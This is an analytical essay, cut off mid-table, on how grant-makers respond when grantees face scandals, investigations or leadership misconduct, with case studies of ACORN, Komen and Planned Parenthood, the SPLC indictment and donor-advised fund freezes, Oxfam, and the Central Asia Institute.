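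By early 2010 ACORN's chapters in New York and California had broken away and changed their names, hoping to recover lost revenue. On March 22 ACORN announced that it would close its remaining state affiliates and field offices by April 1. ACORN's spokesman blamed "declining revenue" and attacks from right-wing activists, according to MPR News' *ACORN disbanding because of money woes, scandal* (2010). ACORN filed for bankruptcy on November 2.

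### Inquiries that came too late

ACORN commissioned the first major review from Scott Harshbarger, a former Massachusetts attorney general at the law firm Proskauer, who published it on December 7, 2009. According to Proskauer's *Independent ACORN Report Says Lax Governance, Rapid Growth Set Stage* (2009), his team found no pattern of intentional, illegal conduct by staff. The team attributed the behaviour in the videos to poor training, missing procedures and weak supervision, which it blamed on leaders who had pursued growth without proper governance.

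Two weeks later the Congressional Research Service found no publicly reported violations of law by ACORN in connection with the videos. On March 1, 2010, Brooklyn prosecutors announced that they had found no criminal conduct at ACORN's office there.

California's attorney general obtained the unedited recordings and published his findings on April 1, as ACORN was closing its offices. O'Keefe had worn a shirt and tie in the offices and had never told workers that he was a pimp. He wore the pimp costume at the start and end of the published videos. According to the California Attorney General's *Brown Releases Report Detailing a Litany of Problems with ACORN* (2010), one worker in San Diego called the police. Another, in San Bernardino, played along and claimed to have murdered her husband, though both her former husbands were alive. The attorney general called some of the workers' behaviour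 "highly inappropriate" but found no crimes under California law in their conversations with the pair. He also found that ACORN was disorganised and lacked adequate controls over its charitable money, although no California agency or private foundation had complained to his office that ACORN misused a grant.

In *ACORN* (2011), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the wider allegations. It identified 22 federal investigations and cases involving ACORN or potentially related groups from fiscal 2005 to 2009. Most had closed without prosecution, but in one, eight people pleaded guilty to voter registration fraud. Auditors at several agencies had also found problems with how these groups recorded their spending of federal grants.

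In December 2009 a federal judge blocked the ban on funding ACORN as a probable bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. She made the order permanent in March 2010, but an appeals court suspended it in April and rejected her reasoning in August. The appeals court sent ACORN's other constitutional claims back to her, and ACORN agreed to drop the case in 2011 because of its bankruptcy (Arocho, *ACORN v. United States*, 2012).

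### Was it a cascade?

ACORN's private funders left more gradually than news reports in October 2009 suggested. Hot Air's *ACORN now losing private foundation grants* (2009), a post on a conservative blog, described them as leaving "at light speed", but it also quoted a Washington Post article reporting that the five best-known funders had stopped over the previous year and a half.

| Funder | What it did | When | Reason it gave |
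|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Campaign | Suspended grants, then ended them | June and November 2008 | Embezzlement, later voter registration |
| Needmor | Suspended grants, then resumed them | June to September 2008 | Embezzlement |
| Ford | Suspended grants | About autumn 2008 | Weak financial controls |
| Annie E. Casey | Stopped making grants | Early 2009 | No complaint about ACORN's work or use of the money |
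| Mott and Marguerite Casey | Suspended or stopped grants | Unknown, by October 2009 | Fiscal responsibility and management structure |
| Bank of America | Withdrew | September 2009, after the videos | Unknown |

JPMorgan Chase had also ended its relationship with ACORN before the videos, according to the Washington Examiner's *ACORN’s corporate donors backing off*. Of the five funders on the Post's list, two clearly left before the videos and one clearly left after. The reasons Mott and Marguerite Casey gave would fit either scandal.

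The exits of 2008 look mostly like separate reactions to the same news. The Catholic Campaign acted too quickly to have been following other funders, and it was worried about its own money. Ford's reason also follows directly from the theft. A cascade does not easily explain why Needmor returned while the Catholic Campaign was still out and Ford was suspending its grants or about to. The conference calls let funders influence one another, but they also let 30 funders learn the same facts, and a joint monitoring committee might have persuaded some to stay.

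Annie E. Casey's exit is harder to explain. The foundation had given ACORN an average of $270,000 a year and thought the grants had produced good results. It may have become nervous after other funders left, lost part of its endowment in the financial crisis, or changed its plans.

The evidence for a cascade is better after the videos, especially among public funders. NeighborWorks America, which distributed federal money for housing advice, offers a clear case of one funder's withdrawal affecting another's decision. ACORN's housing affiliate had been its fourth-largest recipient of foreclosure counselling funds the year before. In his digest of press reports, Cohen (2009) quotes NeighborWorks as saying it had "withheld a decision" on more money while it worked out what the votes in Congress meant. The affiliate was then not among the 122 groups that shared $44 million.

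Congress may have influenced private donors too. In *Acorn v. United States* (2010), the Second Circuit accepted that the ban harmed ACORN's reputation with "other agencies, states, and private donors", but the court was deciding whether ACORN had a right to sue and did not need to find a donor who had left because of the ban. The California attorney general blamed negative publicity for the loss of most of ACORN's foundation money, which suggests that many funders were reacting to the videos themselves.

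Misleading reports could have led more foundations to withdraw. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Scandals Prompt Foundations to Withdraw Money From Acorn* (2009) described Ford as suspending its funding in the wake of the videos, though Ford had done so about a year earlier. The Chronicle later corrected a similar claim about Annie E. Casey. A foundation officer who read this coverage would have believed that several major funders had withdrawn within three weeks. In Granovetter's model, that belief could push the officer's foundation past its threshold.

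Some funders supported ACORN even then. According to Cohen, National Public Radio reported that the California Endowment was about to approve a new $500,000 grant to ACORN. Atlantic Yards Report noted that a collaborative at a Washington community foundation kept the terms of a $50,000 grant unchanged.

It is also unclear how much the foundations' exits contributed to the closure. *ACORN Activists Refuse to Buckle to Video Scandal* (2009) reported that most of the $25 million budget came from members. Annie E. Casey's grants equalled about 1 percent of that budget, and the Catholic Campaign's $1.13 million was less than 5 percent. ACORN had also been shrinking for other reasons. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Scales Back Operations Amid Recession and Scandals* (2009) reported that it had closed 40 percent of its centres since a peak two years earlier, and that a spokesman mainly blamed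 the recession.

ACORN most likely collapsed because two scandals hit it 15 months apart and the first left it with less money to survive the second. The government's withdrawal probably drove some private funders away, but nobody has shown that one foundation's exit caused another's.

### Were the foundations cowards?

After ACORN announced its closure, Wade Rathke compared its funders to roaches that run "when the lights come on". Eisenberg called the funders "cowardly" and said they had "backed away at just the wrong time". Both spoke to The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Local Affiliates Seek to Rise From the Ruins* (2010).

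Eisenberg's point about timing has some merit. ACORN had replaced its leader and begun to reform, and Proskauer described that work as nearly complete when the videos appeared. John Atlas, who wrote a history of ACORN, thought it would have recovered without the videos. If funders leave while a grantee is reforming, other grantees may learn to hide their problems, as Rathke did.

Others thought ACORN had only itself to blame. Nonprofit Quarterly's *An Independent Governance Assessment of ACORN* argued that neither "good works" nor "good politics" can excuse failures of ethics and management. Harshbarger sat on the magazine's board, so it was hardly neutral about his review. But Rick Cohen had made much the same argument in the magazine before the review, in *ACORN's Dilemma and Ours* (2008). He compared Dale Rathke with a parent volunteer who had stolen from a school association and been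 sentenced to jail. Cohen thought progressive groups had to meet the same standard as others, not a higher one.

The governance argument is convincing for the funders that suspended grants in 2008. Dale Rathke had run Citizens Consulting, the affiliate that handled money for the whole ACORN network, so a foundation that supported a blameless local chapter could not be sure its grant was safe. Most of the people who had hidden the theft still worked for ACORN or its affiliates in July 2008. Funders also had reason to doubt the reforms. When two board members sued for financial documents in September, ACORN's executive committee removed them, saying they were damaging the organisation.

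Leaving because of the videos is harder to defend. In September 2009 nobody outside O'Keefe's circle could compare the edited footage with the originals, and Citigroup chose to wait for the official investigations. But the unedited recordings also showed serious misbehaviour, and a funder that already doubted ACORN's management might reasonably have thought the videos confirmed its doubts. The charge of cowardice best fits a foundation that was satisfied with ACORN's management and left only to avoid attention. Annie E. Casey might be an example, but its motives are unknown.

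Needmor's response shows that a funder could take the theft seriously without leaving for good. It stopped paying, waited for ACORN to act and resumed after four months. But Needmor had unusually good reasons to stay involved. It had supported ACORN affiliates for at least ten years. If it gave away the legal minimum of 5 percent of its roughly $25 million in assets, its grants would have totaled about $1.25 million a year, with roughly an eighth going to ACORN. A national foundation with hundreds of grantees had less reason to spend months checking on one of them, so some exits that looked like fear may have been the easiest choice for a busy foundation.

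The experience of ACORN's former chapters also suggests that some funders objected more to its management than to its cause. By April 2010 the California chapter's successor had received nearly $1 million from four foundations in the state, including the California Endowment, and was adding outside board members with financial and legal expertise. The big national foundations had not yet given it anything, but Ford was willing to consider former affiliates that met its standards for "fiscal responsibility, governance, and ethics". The California attorney general doubted that the new group's leaders, who had also run the old chapter, could fix the problems they had brought with them.

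## Rules that bar grantees under investigation

After the theft at ACORN, each foundation had to decide how much the scandal mattered. A funder can avoid such decisions with an eligibility rule, which bars a class of organisations from grants. Many of these rules are uncontroversial. For example, American foundations often give only to organisations that the IRS recognises as charities. Rules against funding organisations under investigation are harder to defend, because an official can open an investigation without proving anything.

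### The argument for a rule

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A charity under investigation is more likely than other charities to have misused money.
2. Prosecutors and regulators can demand documents and testimony, so a funder will rarely find out more than they can.
3. A funder that judges each investigation for itself has to decide which ones are politically motivated, and the politics of its staff will affect the answer.
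4. A rule adopted in advance treats all grantees alike and lets the funder stop without accusing anyone.
5. A funder can resume grants after a pause, but it can rarely recover money that a grantee has misspent.
6. The funder should therefore stop grants to any organisation under investigation until the investigation ends.

Equal treatment matters especially to donor-advised fund sponsors because their account holders disagree about politics. If staff blocked only the charities whose prosecutors they trusted, donors on both sides would suspect them of bias. Some evidence suggests that DAFgiving360, the sponsor affiliated with Charles Schwab, is even-handed. Its predecessor stopped grants to charities affiliated with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, during an investigation, and the NRA has since returned to its list of grantees, according to the Miami Herald's *Schwab affiliate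 halts customer donations to Southern Poverty Law Center*.

The premise that investigated charities are more likely to have misused money depends on how officials choose their targets. Suppose 5 percent of charities misuse money, and each year officials investigate 20 percent of those but only 1 percent of honest charities. An investigated charity then has a 51 percent chance of having misused money. If officials dislike a certain kind of charity and investigate 10 percent of the honest ones, the chance for that kind falls to about 10 percent. A funder that gave investigations the same weight in both cases would badly misjudge the risk in one of them. *If Federal Courts Don't Trust This DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?* (Rush, Marks and Schulkin, 2026) raises this problem about the current Justice Department.

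### Objections

Barring grantees under investigation gives anyone who can open an investigation power over a charity's income. In Simani's ProPublica article on donor-advised funds, Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, asked whether sponsors would stop grants if a prosecutor in any one of thousands of counties brought an indictment. Even if each of the 50 state attorneys general had only an independent 1 percent chance of investigating a charity in a given year, the charity would have a roughly 40 percent chance of facing at least one investigation. Members of Congress can open inquiries too, and Samuel Brunson of Loyola University Chicago warned that a hostile legislator could harm charities this way "without having to prove anything".

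The grantee also loses money before anyone has decided whether it did wrong, and lifting the pause later doesn't help it pay staff in the meantime. Larkfield, the invented research group, ran out of money nine months after its main funder suspended a grant, and a criminal case can easily take longer than that to reach trial. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, called such cut-offs "a penalty in advance of due process" in a statement that Nonprofit Law Blog reproduced. The charity loses the same amount even if, as a funder could argue, refusing a grant is not a punishment because no charity has a right to one. An official who wants to hurt a charity therefore has less need to win in court.

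Finally, a funder may enforce the rule against some grantees and not others. Its staff are then still making the political judgments that the rule was meant to spare them, but they can deny doing so.

### Komen and Planned Parenthood

Susan G. Komen for the Cure, a breast cancer charity, had for years paid Planned Parenthood affiliates to provide breast exams. Opponents of abortion had long objected to the grants because Planned Parenthood also provides abortions. The grants totaled about $680,000 in 2011, less than 0.1 percent of Planned Parenthood's budget of roughly $1 billion.

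In 2011 Komen adopted a rule against funding organisations under investigation by local, state or federal authorities. Cliff Stearns, a Republican congressman from Florida, had opened an inquiry that September into whether Planned Parenthood had spent public money on abortions. As chairman of a House oversight subcommittee, he could start it with a letter demanding documents. The inquiry had produced no findings when the Associated Press reported on January 31, 2012 that Komen was ending its grants to Planned Parenthood.

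Komen's explanation soon changed. A spokeswoman had cited the new rule, but on February 2 Nancy Brinker, Komen's founder and chief executive, emphasised that Komen wanted to fund groups that provided mammograms themselves instead of referring women elsewhere. The same day, Jeffrey Goldberg reported in The Atlantic that, according to people familiar with the decision, Komen had adopted the rule as an excuse to drop Planned Parenthood. Mollie Williams, who ran Komen's community health programmes, had resigned in protest. Komen also kept a $7.5 million research grant to Penn State's medical centre, although federal officials were investigating the university over its handling of child abuse allegations against a former football coach.

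On February 3 Komen apologised and promised to change the rule so that "disqualifying investigations must be criminal and conclusive in nature and not political". By then Planned Parenthood had raised more than $3 million, over four times what Komen had given it in 2011. Karen Handel, Komen's senior vice president for public policy, resigned on February 7. She had opposed public funding for Planned Parenthood when she ran for governor of Georgia in 2010. In August Brinker announced that she would step down as chief executive, and Komen's president also left that year.

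Komen's income fell by about $77 million, or 22 percent, in the fiscal year that ended in March 2013. The controversy probably caused much of the fall, but not necessarily all of it. When Komen cancelled half of its three-day fundraising walks in 2013, it said that participation had been weak for four years. The figures also don't show how many donors left because Komen dropped Planned Parenthood and how many left because it reversed that decision. Still, if the withdrawal caused only a tenth of the fall, it cost Komen about eleven times its annual grants to Planned Parenthood.

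### Why leaving was worse than staying

Komen had reason to worry about keeping the grants. In December 2011, its link to Planned Parenthood led a Christian publisher to recall a pink Bible whose sales raised money for Komen. Handel later argued in her book *Planned Bullyhood* that Komen had only wanted to get out of the abortion dispute and that Planned Parenthood had turned its exit into a political fight.

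But Komen could not leave the dispute by dropping one side. While the grants continued, most supporters of abortion rights who ran in Komen's races had no reason to think about them, and opponents who cared strongly had often stopped giving already. Ending the grants gave a large new group a reason to be angry, and restoring them angered the people who had just praised Komen. People could also blame current leaders for the withdrawal, which was recent and deliberate, but few could blame them for the grants, which were an old arrangement.

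The rule made the anger worse. If Komen had openly said it no longer wanted to work with an abortion provider, supporters would have argued about that choice. Because it cited a neutral rule and then a different reason, they also argued about whether it was telling the truth, and the Penn State grant gave them good reason to doubt it. Planned Parenthood could mobilize its enormous list of supporters within hours. A small clinic in the same position would probably have lost its grant with little public notice.

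A funder considering leaving should therefore estimate the cost of a backlash against its exit as well as the cost of staying. If Komen had expected to lose $2 million in donations by keeping the grants, a 10 percent chance of losing $30 million by withdrawing (an expected loss of $3 million) would still have made leaving the worse option, even before counting the women who would miss an examination.

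### The Southern Poverty Law Center

The criminal case against the SPLC concerns its use of paid informants inside extremist groups. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Charges Southern Poverty Law Center for Wire Fraud*, the SPLC secretly paid more than $3 million between 2014 and 2023 to people associated with groups such as the Ku Klux Klan. Prosecutors say this defrauded donors, and that the SPLC lied to banks about the accounts it used. News From The States' *Former SPLC executive pleads not guilty in DOJ prosecution of nonprofit* (2026) reported the SPLC's response that the programme, which it has since ended, saved lives, and that it needed shell companies to protect informants' identities.

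Within about ten days of the indictment on April 21, 2026, Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and DAFgiving360 had blocked grants to the SPLC. Fidelity told a donor that the SPLC was "not an eligible grant recipient during the ongoing investigation". Vanguard told another that "allegations and/or charges" might call into question the SPLC's ability to carry out its charitable purpose. DAFgiving360 said it may suspend grants when a governing body investigates a charity it oversees.

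According to ProPublica, Vanguard pauses payments when a charity faces formal charges, while the other two sponsors say only that they "may" or "might" stop when a charity comes under investigation. Vanguard's rule applies later and gives its staff less discretion. Vanguard described its decision to ProPublica as a "procedural pause" and "not a value judgment".

ProPublica found several charities that Fidelity or DAFgiving360 had continued to fund during official action against them:

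| Charity | Official action | Sponsors that kept making grants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providence, a Catholic hospital system | Washington's attorney general sued over its billing of poor patients | Fidelity and DAFgiving360 | Providence agreed to $150 million in refunds and debt relief |
| Grand Canyon University | Federal fine of $38 million and a lawsuit over its advertising and calls to consumers | Fidelity and DAFgiving360 | The government withdrew the fine and dropped the case |
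| IDEA Public Schools, a Texas charter network | State regulator investigated lavish spending | Fidelity | IDEA repaid $28.7 million and the state put it under a conservator |
| VDARE Foundation, publisher of a white nationalist website | New York's attorney general investigated misuse of its assets | DAFgiving360 | The state sued in 2025 and the case remains open |

At least 20 universities under federal investigation also remained on both sponsors' lists. A strict rule would have cut off Grand Canyon over an accusation the government later abandoned, but it would also have stopped grants to two charities that later paid large sums. ProPublica picked these cases because they looked inconsistent, so they don't show how often a strict rule would lead to either outcome.

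The sponsors could reasonably argue that a criminal indictment is more serious than a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry, but Fidelity and DAFgiving360 did not write that distinction into their policies. Fidelity also mentioned an investigation, not an indictment, in its message to the donor. The sponsors may also miss many investigations, since Fidelity alone lists more than a million possible grantees. If they mostly react to what they see in the news, famous charities will lose grants more often than obscure ones accused of the same thing. Not knowing is a less convincing explanation in VDARE's case, since VDARE announced on its homepage that it was under investigation.

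ProPublica found no evidence that the sponsors favoured one political side. It identified 22 charities that Fidelity had once funded but no longer listed, including the conservative Epoch Times, pro-Israel groups and a progressive group with financial ties to a Palestinian organisation. Of the seven that replied to ProPublica, four said Fidelity had given them no answer or an unclear one. A source told ProPublica that donors could still request grants to unlisted charities by entering the charities' details manually, but Fidelity turned down two donors who tried. Months later, the SPLC did not know whether it had any way to be relisted.

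The SPLC can survive the freeze. It received $20 million through the three sponsors over three years, and they supplied roughly 7 percent of its contributions in 2025. Nonprofit Law Blog puts its endowment at more than $738 million, almost all of which it may legally spend, so it could replace the lost donations for about a century. Smaller charities don't have such reserves. Nonviolence International, one of the groups missing from Fidelity's list, said it would have to make deep cuts to its training and education programmes if the money did not resume.

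### Protest without a reversal

On May 5, donors, foundations and advisers published an open letter asking the sponsors to restore grants to the SPLC. They said they were prepared to advise their members and clients to "reconsider their relationships and investments" with the three institutions (Democracy Alliance, *Major Donors, Donor Networks, and Foundations Call on Fidelity, Vanguard, and Charles Schwab*, 2026). At Schwab's annual meeting two weeks later, investors with more than $4.4 trillion in assets challenged the company's leaders over the freeze, according to As You Sow's *Schwab Investors Controlling $4.3 Trillion Demand Answers* (2026). The Free Your DAF campaign's *A Toolkit for DAF Holders* offered account holders template letters and help in moving to other sponsors. Color Of Change reported delivering nearly 60,000 signatures to Fidelity's Boston headquarters in *Fidelity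 is helping Trump blacklist civil rights groups*.

The 16 state attorneys general who wrote to the sponsors on May 21, all Democrats, complained that the sponsors would not disclose which other charities they had paused. In their letter, published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, they said they feared the freeze would help "sham investigations" suppress lawful groups. But they did not threaten to investigate the sponsors, and by August they had received no reply.

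Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, by contrast, announced his own investigation of the SPLC on May 18 (Washington Examiner, *Paxton opens investigation into SPLC as judge sets trial for fraud case*, 2026). Even if the federal case collapsed, a sponsor that barred charities under any investigation could therefore still exclude the SPLC. Vanguard's policy on formal charges would not keep the SPLC excluded unless Texas also brought charges.

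Komen gave in after three days, while the sponsors were still holding out months later. The difference is largely due to who could punish each of them for leaving.

| Funder | Who could punish it for leaving | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Komen | Donors, race participants, corporate partners and local affiliates | Stop giving, running or co-operating immediately |
| Donor-advised fund sponsors | Account holders and state regulators | Stop adding money, move balances to another sponsor, or investigate |
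| Endowed foundation with no living donor | Almost nobody outside it | Criticise it |

Komen had to raise its income each year from people who cared about women's health, whereas a donor-advised fund sponsor already owns the money in its accounts, and an angry donor cannot take it back. Dawn Piccolo, a retired Fidelity executive who has had an account since the 1990s, told ProPublica that she had stopped adding money and planned to move her balance to another sponsor. But most account holders may never notice the policy. Vanguard says it denies fewer than half a percent of recommended grants each year, and many people choose a sponsor because their investments are already with its affiliated brokerage.

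The sponsors may also have more to fear from keeping a grantee than Komen did. Federal agencies regulate the brokerages that share the sponsors' names and customers, and the president had publicly attacked the SPLC. Nobody has shown that these pressures influenced the sponsors, whose written policies predate the indictment. Deone Powell, Vanguard Charitable's former general counsel, did not expect the protests to bring immediate change, because financial institutions dislike risk and rarely alter their policies.

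### The criminal case so far

The prosecution survived its first serious challenge on August 7, when Judge Emily Marks refused to dismiss the indictment as vindictive. She ruled that the SPLC had not produced enough evidence of an improper motive. A sponsor could reasonably cite the ruling against donors who call the case an obvious sham. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Southern Poverty Law Center* notes that showing vindictiveness is a high burden for a defendant, so the ruling does not show that the charges are true or that politics played no part in them.

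Olson (2026), in *Judge Denies Motion to Toss SPLC Indictment*, considers the bank charges much stronger than the donor fraud charges. Federal law makes it a crime to tell a bank almost any lie meant to influence it, even for a good purpose. But the SPLC's use of informants was hardly a secret, and Olson thinks most of its donors would have applauded it. A jury could convict the SPLC of misleading banks without finding that it had deceived any donors.

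In August prosecutors raised the number of charges to 14 and added a second defendant, former employee Heidi Beirich, who supervised the informant programme from 2012 to 2019. She and the SPLC have pleaded not guilty. Marks moved the trial from October 5, 2026 to February 1, 2027 because Beirich's lawyers needed more time. The SPLC had asked for a separate trial, citing the sponsors' freeze as one harm of delay. *Judge Rejects Leftist Group's Motion to Sever Its Case From Former CFO* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that Marks called the consequences "regrettable" but kept the cases together. The freeze will have lasted more than nine months before a jury hears any evidence.

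Lynch reported in *Southern Poverty Law Center alleges DOJ is treating star witness...* that the SPLC asked in late October to subpoena a former informant who had been voluntarily giving prosecutors material. The charges were still pending in early November. Crozier (2026) reported then, in *SPLC was suspected of more crimes than current charges show*, that the Justice Department had also reviewed allegations that went far beyond those charges.

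### What a better rule would specify

Mayer suggests that sponsors simply rely on the IRS's list of eligible charities. The IRS can investigate a charity and revoke its tax exemption, and the charity can appeal. This rule would be easy to apply consistently, but a funder could keep paying a charity long after serious problems became known. The Epoch Times was still on the IRS list after its chief financial officer pleaded guilty to federal money-laundering charges in July 2026.

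Komen's promise to count only "criminal and conclusive" investigations has a similar weakness. ACORN's executives hid an embezzlement from the police for years, so a funder that waited for a conviction would have done nothing about a theft ACORN admitted. Excluding "political" investigations also forces staff to decide which investigations are political, which is one of the judgments a rule should spare them.

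A better rule would tie the funder's response to the stage of the proceedings:

| Stage | Response |
|---|---|
| An official opens an inquiry | Ask the grantee about it and keep paying |
| Prosecutors bring charges or a regulator sues | Keep paying during a 30-day review, then pause only if the allegations are serious enough |
| The grantee admits wrongdoing, or a court rules against it | Stop, unless the grantee shows that it has fixed the problem |

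The rule would also have to define "serious enough", and a useful test is whether the allegations, if true, would put the next grant at risk. Theft by the current finance director would meet this test, but a dispute over an old parking fine would not. Strong evidence from an audit or the grantee's own documents should allow a funder to pause at any stage, because the funder doesn't have to trust an official.

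The grantee should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to someone who did not make the decision. An appeal would let the SPLC ask why Fidelity had treated Providence differently, and Fidelity would have to explain its reasons, which might be good ones.

Each pause should also expire after 90 days unless the funder renews it in writing. The SPLC would then have had three reviews before its February trial. ProPublica identified 22 charities, and reviewing each one every 90 days would mean about 88 reviews a year. Fidelity could presumably handle that, even if including smaller charities doubled the number.

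Under such a rule, Komen would have kept funding Planned Parenthood, because a congressman's letter only opens an inquiry. The SPLC is a harder case because it faces criminal charges that a court has allowed to proceed. But it has ended the programme they concern, and a sponsor could limit new grants to other work, such as its civil rights lawsuits, so continuing with restrictions is probably the better choice. A sponsor more worried about the alleged lies to banks could still defend a pause if it treated other charities facing comparable charges the same way.

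## Leadership misconduct at a grantee

A director can harass staff or spend a charity's money on holidays for years before any official notices. A funder that hears about it before officials do has to judge the conduct for itself.

Misconduct by a grantee's leaders means actual wrongdoing, including concealing other people's wrongdoing, rather than holding unpopular opinions. One test is whether the conduct would still be wrong if the grantee's critics shared all its views. Charging a family holiday to the charity's credit card would still be wrong, but publishing a lawful essay in favour of abolishing prisons would not. The risk that opponents will exploit real misconduct for political ends, as Wade Rathke feared they would at ACORN, is no reason to overlook it.

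### Sorting the cases

How a funder should respond depends on whether anyone has established the facts, how many people share the blame, and what the board did when it found out.

An allegation becomes a finding when the accused person admits it, or when a court, a regulator or an independent investigator establishes it. Many cases fall between rumour and finding. For example, a law firm's notes of interviews with three complainants are much better evidence than a rumour, but they don't establish that the misconduct happened.

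Replacing the leader may be enough if they acted alone, but it will not solve much if colleagues falsified the accounts or punished people who complained.

The board's reaction is probably the best guide to the future, because the same board will handle the next complaint. A board that discovered a theft, told its funders and dismissed the thief has shown that it can deal with one. Funders can't conclude the same about a grantee just because it has never reported a theft, since it may never have looked for one.

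### Oxfam GB

In February 2018 The Times reported that staff of Oxfam, a British aid charity, had paid local women for sex in Haiti in 2011, after the earthquake. Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible for foreign aid, told Parliament that the concern was about "what Oxfam did next" as well as the abuse itself. According to DFID's *International Development Secretary’s statement to Parliament on Oxfam and safeguarding* (2018), Oxfam had not fully informed its regulator or its donors. It had also reported nobody to the police, although its own investigation could not rule out that some of those paid were children.

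Mordaunt demanded that Oxfam give its evidence to the Haitian authorities, report the staff involved to their own governments, and explain how it would handle future allegations. Oxfam agreed not to bid for new government money until her department was satisfied. It continued to receive money it had already bid for, according to Civil Society's *Government lifts Oxfam’s funding ban as charity reports £373m income* (2022).

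The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, concluded its inquiry in June 2019 with a finding of mismanagement and an official warning. Oxfam's reports on Haiti had not been "as full and frank" as they should have been, partly because the charity wanted to protect its reputation and donor relationships. Oxfam also appeared to have treated senior staff more leniently than junior staff. The Commission ended its special supervision once Oxfam had completed most of a list of 100 reforms.

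Much of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with the misconduct in Haiti. Oxfam planned £16 million of cuts after losing public donations and institutional funding (Devex, *Oxfam to begin £16M cuts with office and support functions*). In May 2018 it said it would have to make 100 British staff redundant (Civil Society, *Oxfam to make 100 UK staff redundant*, 2018). A spokeswoman said it also had less money for clean water and food (Civil Society, *Oxfam to cut programmes after sex scandal costs it £16m*).

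The government's pause had little effect at first because existing programmes continued, but the effect became severe as they ended. Oxfam's income from the British government fell from £21.8 million in 2017–18 to £231,000 in 2021–22. Ministers let Oxfam bid again in early 2021, then barred it within weeks over new allegations in the Democratic Republic of Congo, as The Independent's *UK suspends Oxfam funding over sexual misconduct claims* reported. They lifted the second ban in November 2022.

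The second ban is harder to defend than the first. Oxfam had already suspended two of its workers in Congo, which is what a funder should want a charity to do. Barring a charity soon after it acts on complaints may teach other charities to keep quiet, though the government did have reason to ask whether three years of reform had worked. The Disasters Emergency Committee, which runs joint appeals for British aid charities, had taken a milder approach after the regulator's 2019 report, keeping Oxfam eligible for its appeals and promising to monitor the reforms closely (DEC's *Oxfam*).

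### The Central Asia Institute

Greg Mortenson co-founded the Central Asia Institute, a Montana charity that builds schools in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and co-wrote the best-selling *Three Cups of Tea* about its work. The watchdog CharityWatch criticised the charity's accounts in *Nobel Prize Nominee’s Charity Wins No Award for Accountability* (2010). A year later the television programme *60 Minutes* accused Mortenson of mismanaging money and making up parts of his books. Montana's attorney general opened an inquiry into the charity's finances two days after the broadcast.

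The Montana Department of Justice's *Montana Attorney General’s Investigative Report of Greg Mortenson and Central Asia Institute* (2012) reports that the charity spent $3.96 million on copies of Mortenson's books, which it bought from retailers, so he earned royalties on them. He agreed in 2008 to give the charity an amount equal to those royalties, but had paid nothing by early April 2011. He also accepted travel fees from event organisers for trips the charity had paid for, and charged clothes and vacations to the charity. The charity could produce receipts for only 38 percent of its credit card charges in eight sample months.

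The board had known about the weak controls for years. Three directors had left in 2002 after conflict with Mortenson, and two of them had repeatedly asked for proof that his spending was worthwhile. When an audit of the 2003 accounts found serious weaknesses, the remaining directors stopped commissioning audits for several years. They believed the charity could not survive without Mortenson. The charity and Mortenson said in a joint statement that the board had faced a "Hobson's choice" over how hard to press him when his tours were bringing in so much support.

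The attorney general found no grounds for a criminal case and thought the charity was "worth saving". Under a settlement in April 2012, Mortenson had to repay $980,000 plus any improper personal charges that auditors found. He also lost his vote on the board and any role in overseeing money. The other two board members had to leave within a year, and the charity had to appoint at least seven directors. CharityWatch objected to letting the board that had failed choose its own successors. Mortenson stayed on the payroll until January 2016, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Central Asia Institute*.

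Contributions fell from $22.9 million in fiscal 2010 to $4.0 million in 2012 and $2.2 million in 2014, and had not recovered by 2024, when they were $2.3 million. About 1,270 lapsed donors had returned by May 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Three Cups’ Author’s Nonprofit Reports Fundraising Rebound* (2015). The scandal probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since Mortenson gave 142 talks in 2010 and stopped touring in April 2011. The charity had raised less than $1 million a year before his first book came out.

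Large reserves protected the schools for a while. In fiscal 2014 the charity spent $9.4 million, more than twice its revenue. A charity without reserves would have had to cut its programmes almost immediately.

### The Humane Society of the United States

In December 2017 the board of the Humane Society, an animal welfare charity, hired a law firm to investigate its chief executive, Wayne Pacelle (AVMA's *HSUS CEO resigns amid sexual harassment claims*). The lawyers recorded harassment complaints from three women, dating back to 2005 (WGBH's *Humane Society Retains CEO After Sexual Harassment Allegations*, 2018). Pacelle denied wrongdoing and stayed in his job during the inquiry. His staying dismayed some donors, who thought it would discourage other employees from coming forward (Bangor Daily News' *Accusations of harassment at Humane Society spur donor backlash*, 2018).

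On February 1, 2018, after a seven-hour meeting, the board voted to keep Pacelle and end the inquiry. Seven of its 31 members resigned in protest. One donor said his foundation would not renew a $100,000 grant, according to Northern Ag Network's *Wayne Pacelle Resigns as HSUS CEO*. Pacelle resigned the day after the vote. *Humane Society C.E.O. Resigns Amid Sexual Harassment Allegations* (Bosman, Stevens and Bromwich, 2018) described an uprising by staff and donors before his resignation.

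The donors got the result they wanted within a day, but they were not solely responsible for it, because employees were also in revolt and two of the accusers had gone public. The board had stopped the inquiry before it could settle what had happened, which was unfair to either the women or Pacelle, depending on who was right.

### The San Francisco Parks Alliance

Funders can also discover misconduct too late to save the grantee. The San Francisco Parks Alliance raised private money for parks and held funds for about 80 community groups. In 2025 its leaders admitted covering running costs with at least $3.8 million that donors had restricted to particular projects. The mayor suspended city funding, and the city opened civil and criminal investigations (KQED's *SF Parks Alliance to Shut Down Amid Misspending Scandal*). The misspent money included $1.9 million of a $3 million gift from the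 Baker Street Foundation for a waterfront park, according to GrowSF's *SF Parks Alliance Funding Paused Amid Financial Scandal* (2025). The Alliance closed in June.

The Alliance's former chief executive learned by May 2024 that the organization was misusing restricted money, and the head of the city's parks department learned in June that the Alliance was short of cash. Neither warned the Port of San Francisco, which sought bids in July for work on the same waterfront park. The Port then had to find $1.54 million that the Alliance was supposed to provide (Mission Local, 2025).

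### What a funder can do

A funder has many options besides carrying on and walking away. The table lists them roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Response | When it fits | Effect on staff and beneficiaries who did no wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the board for an account | Any credible allegation | Very little, unless a careless question identifies a complainant |
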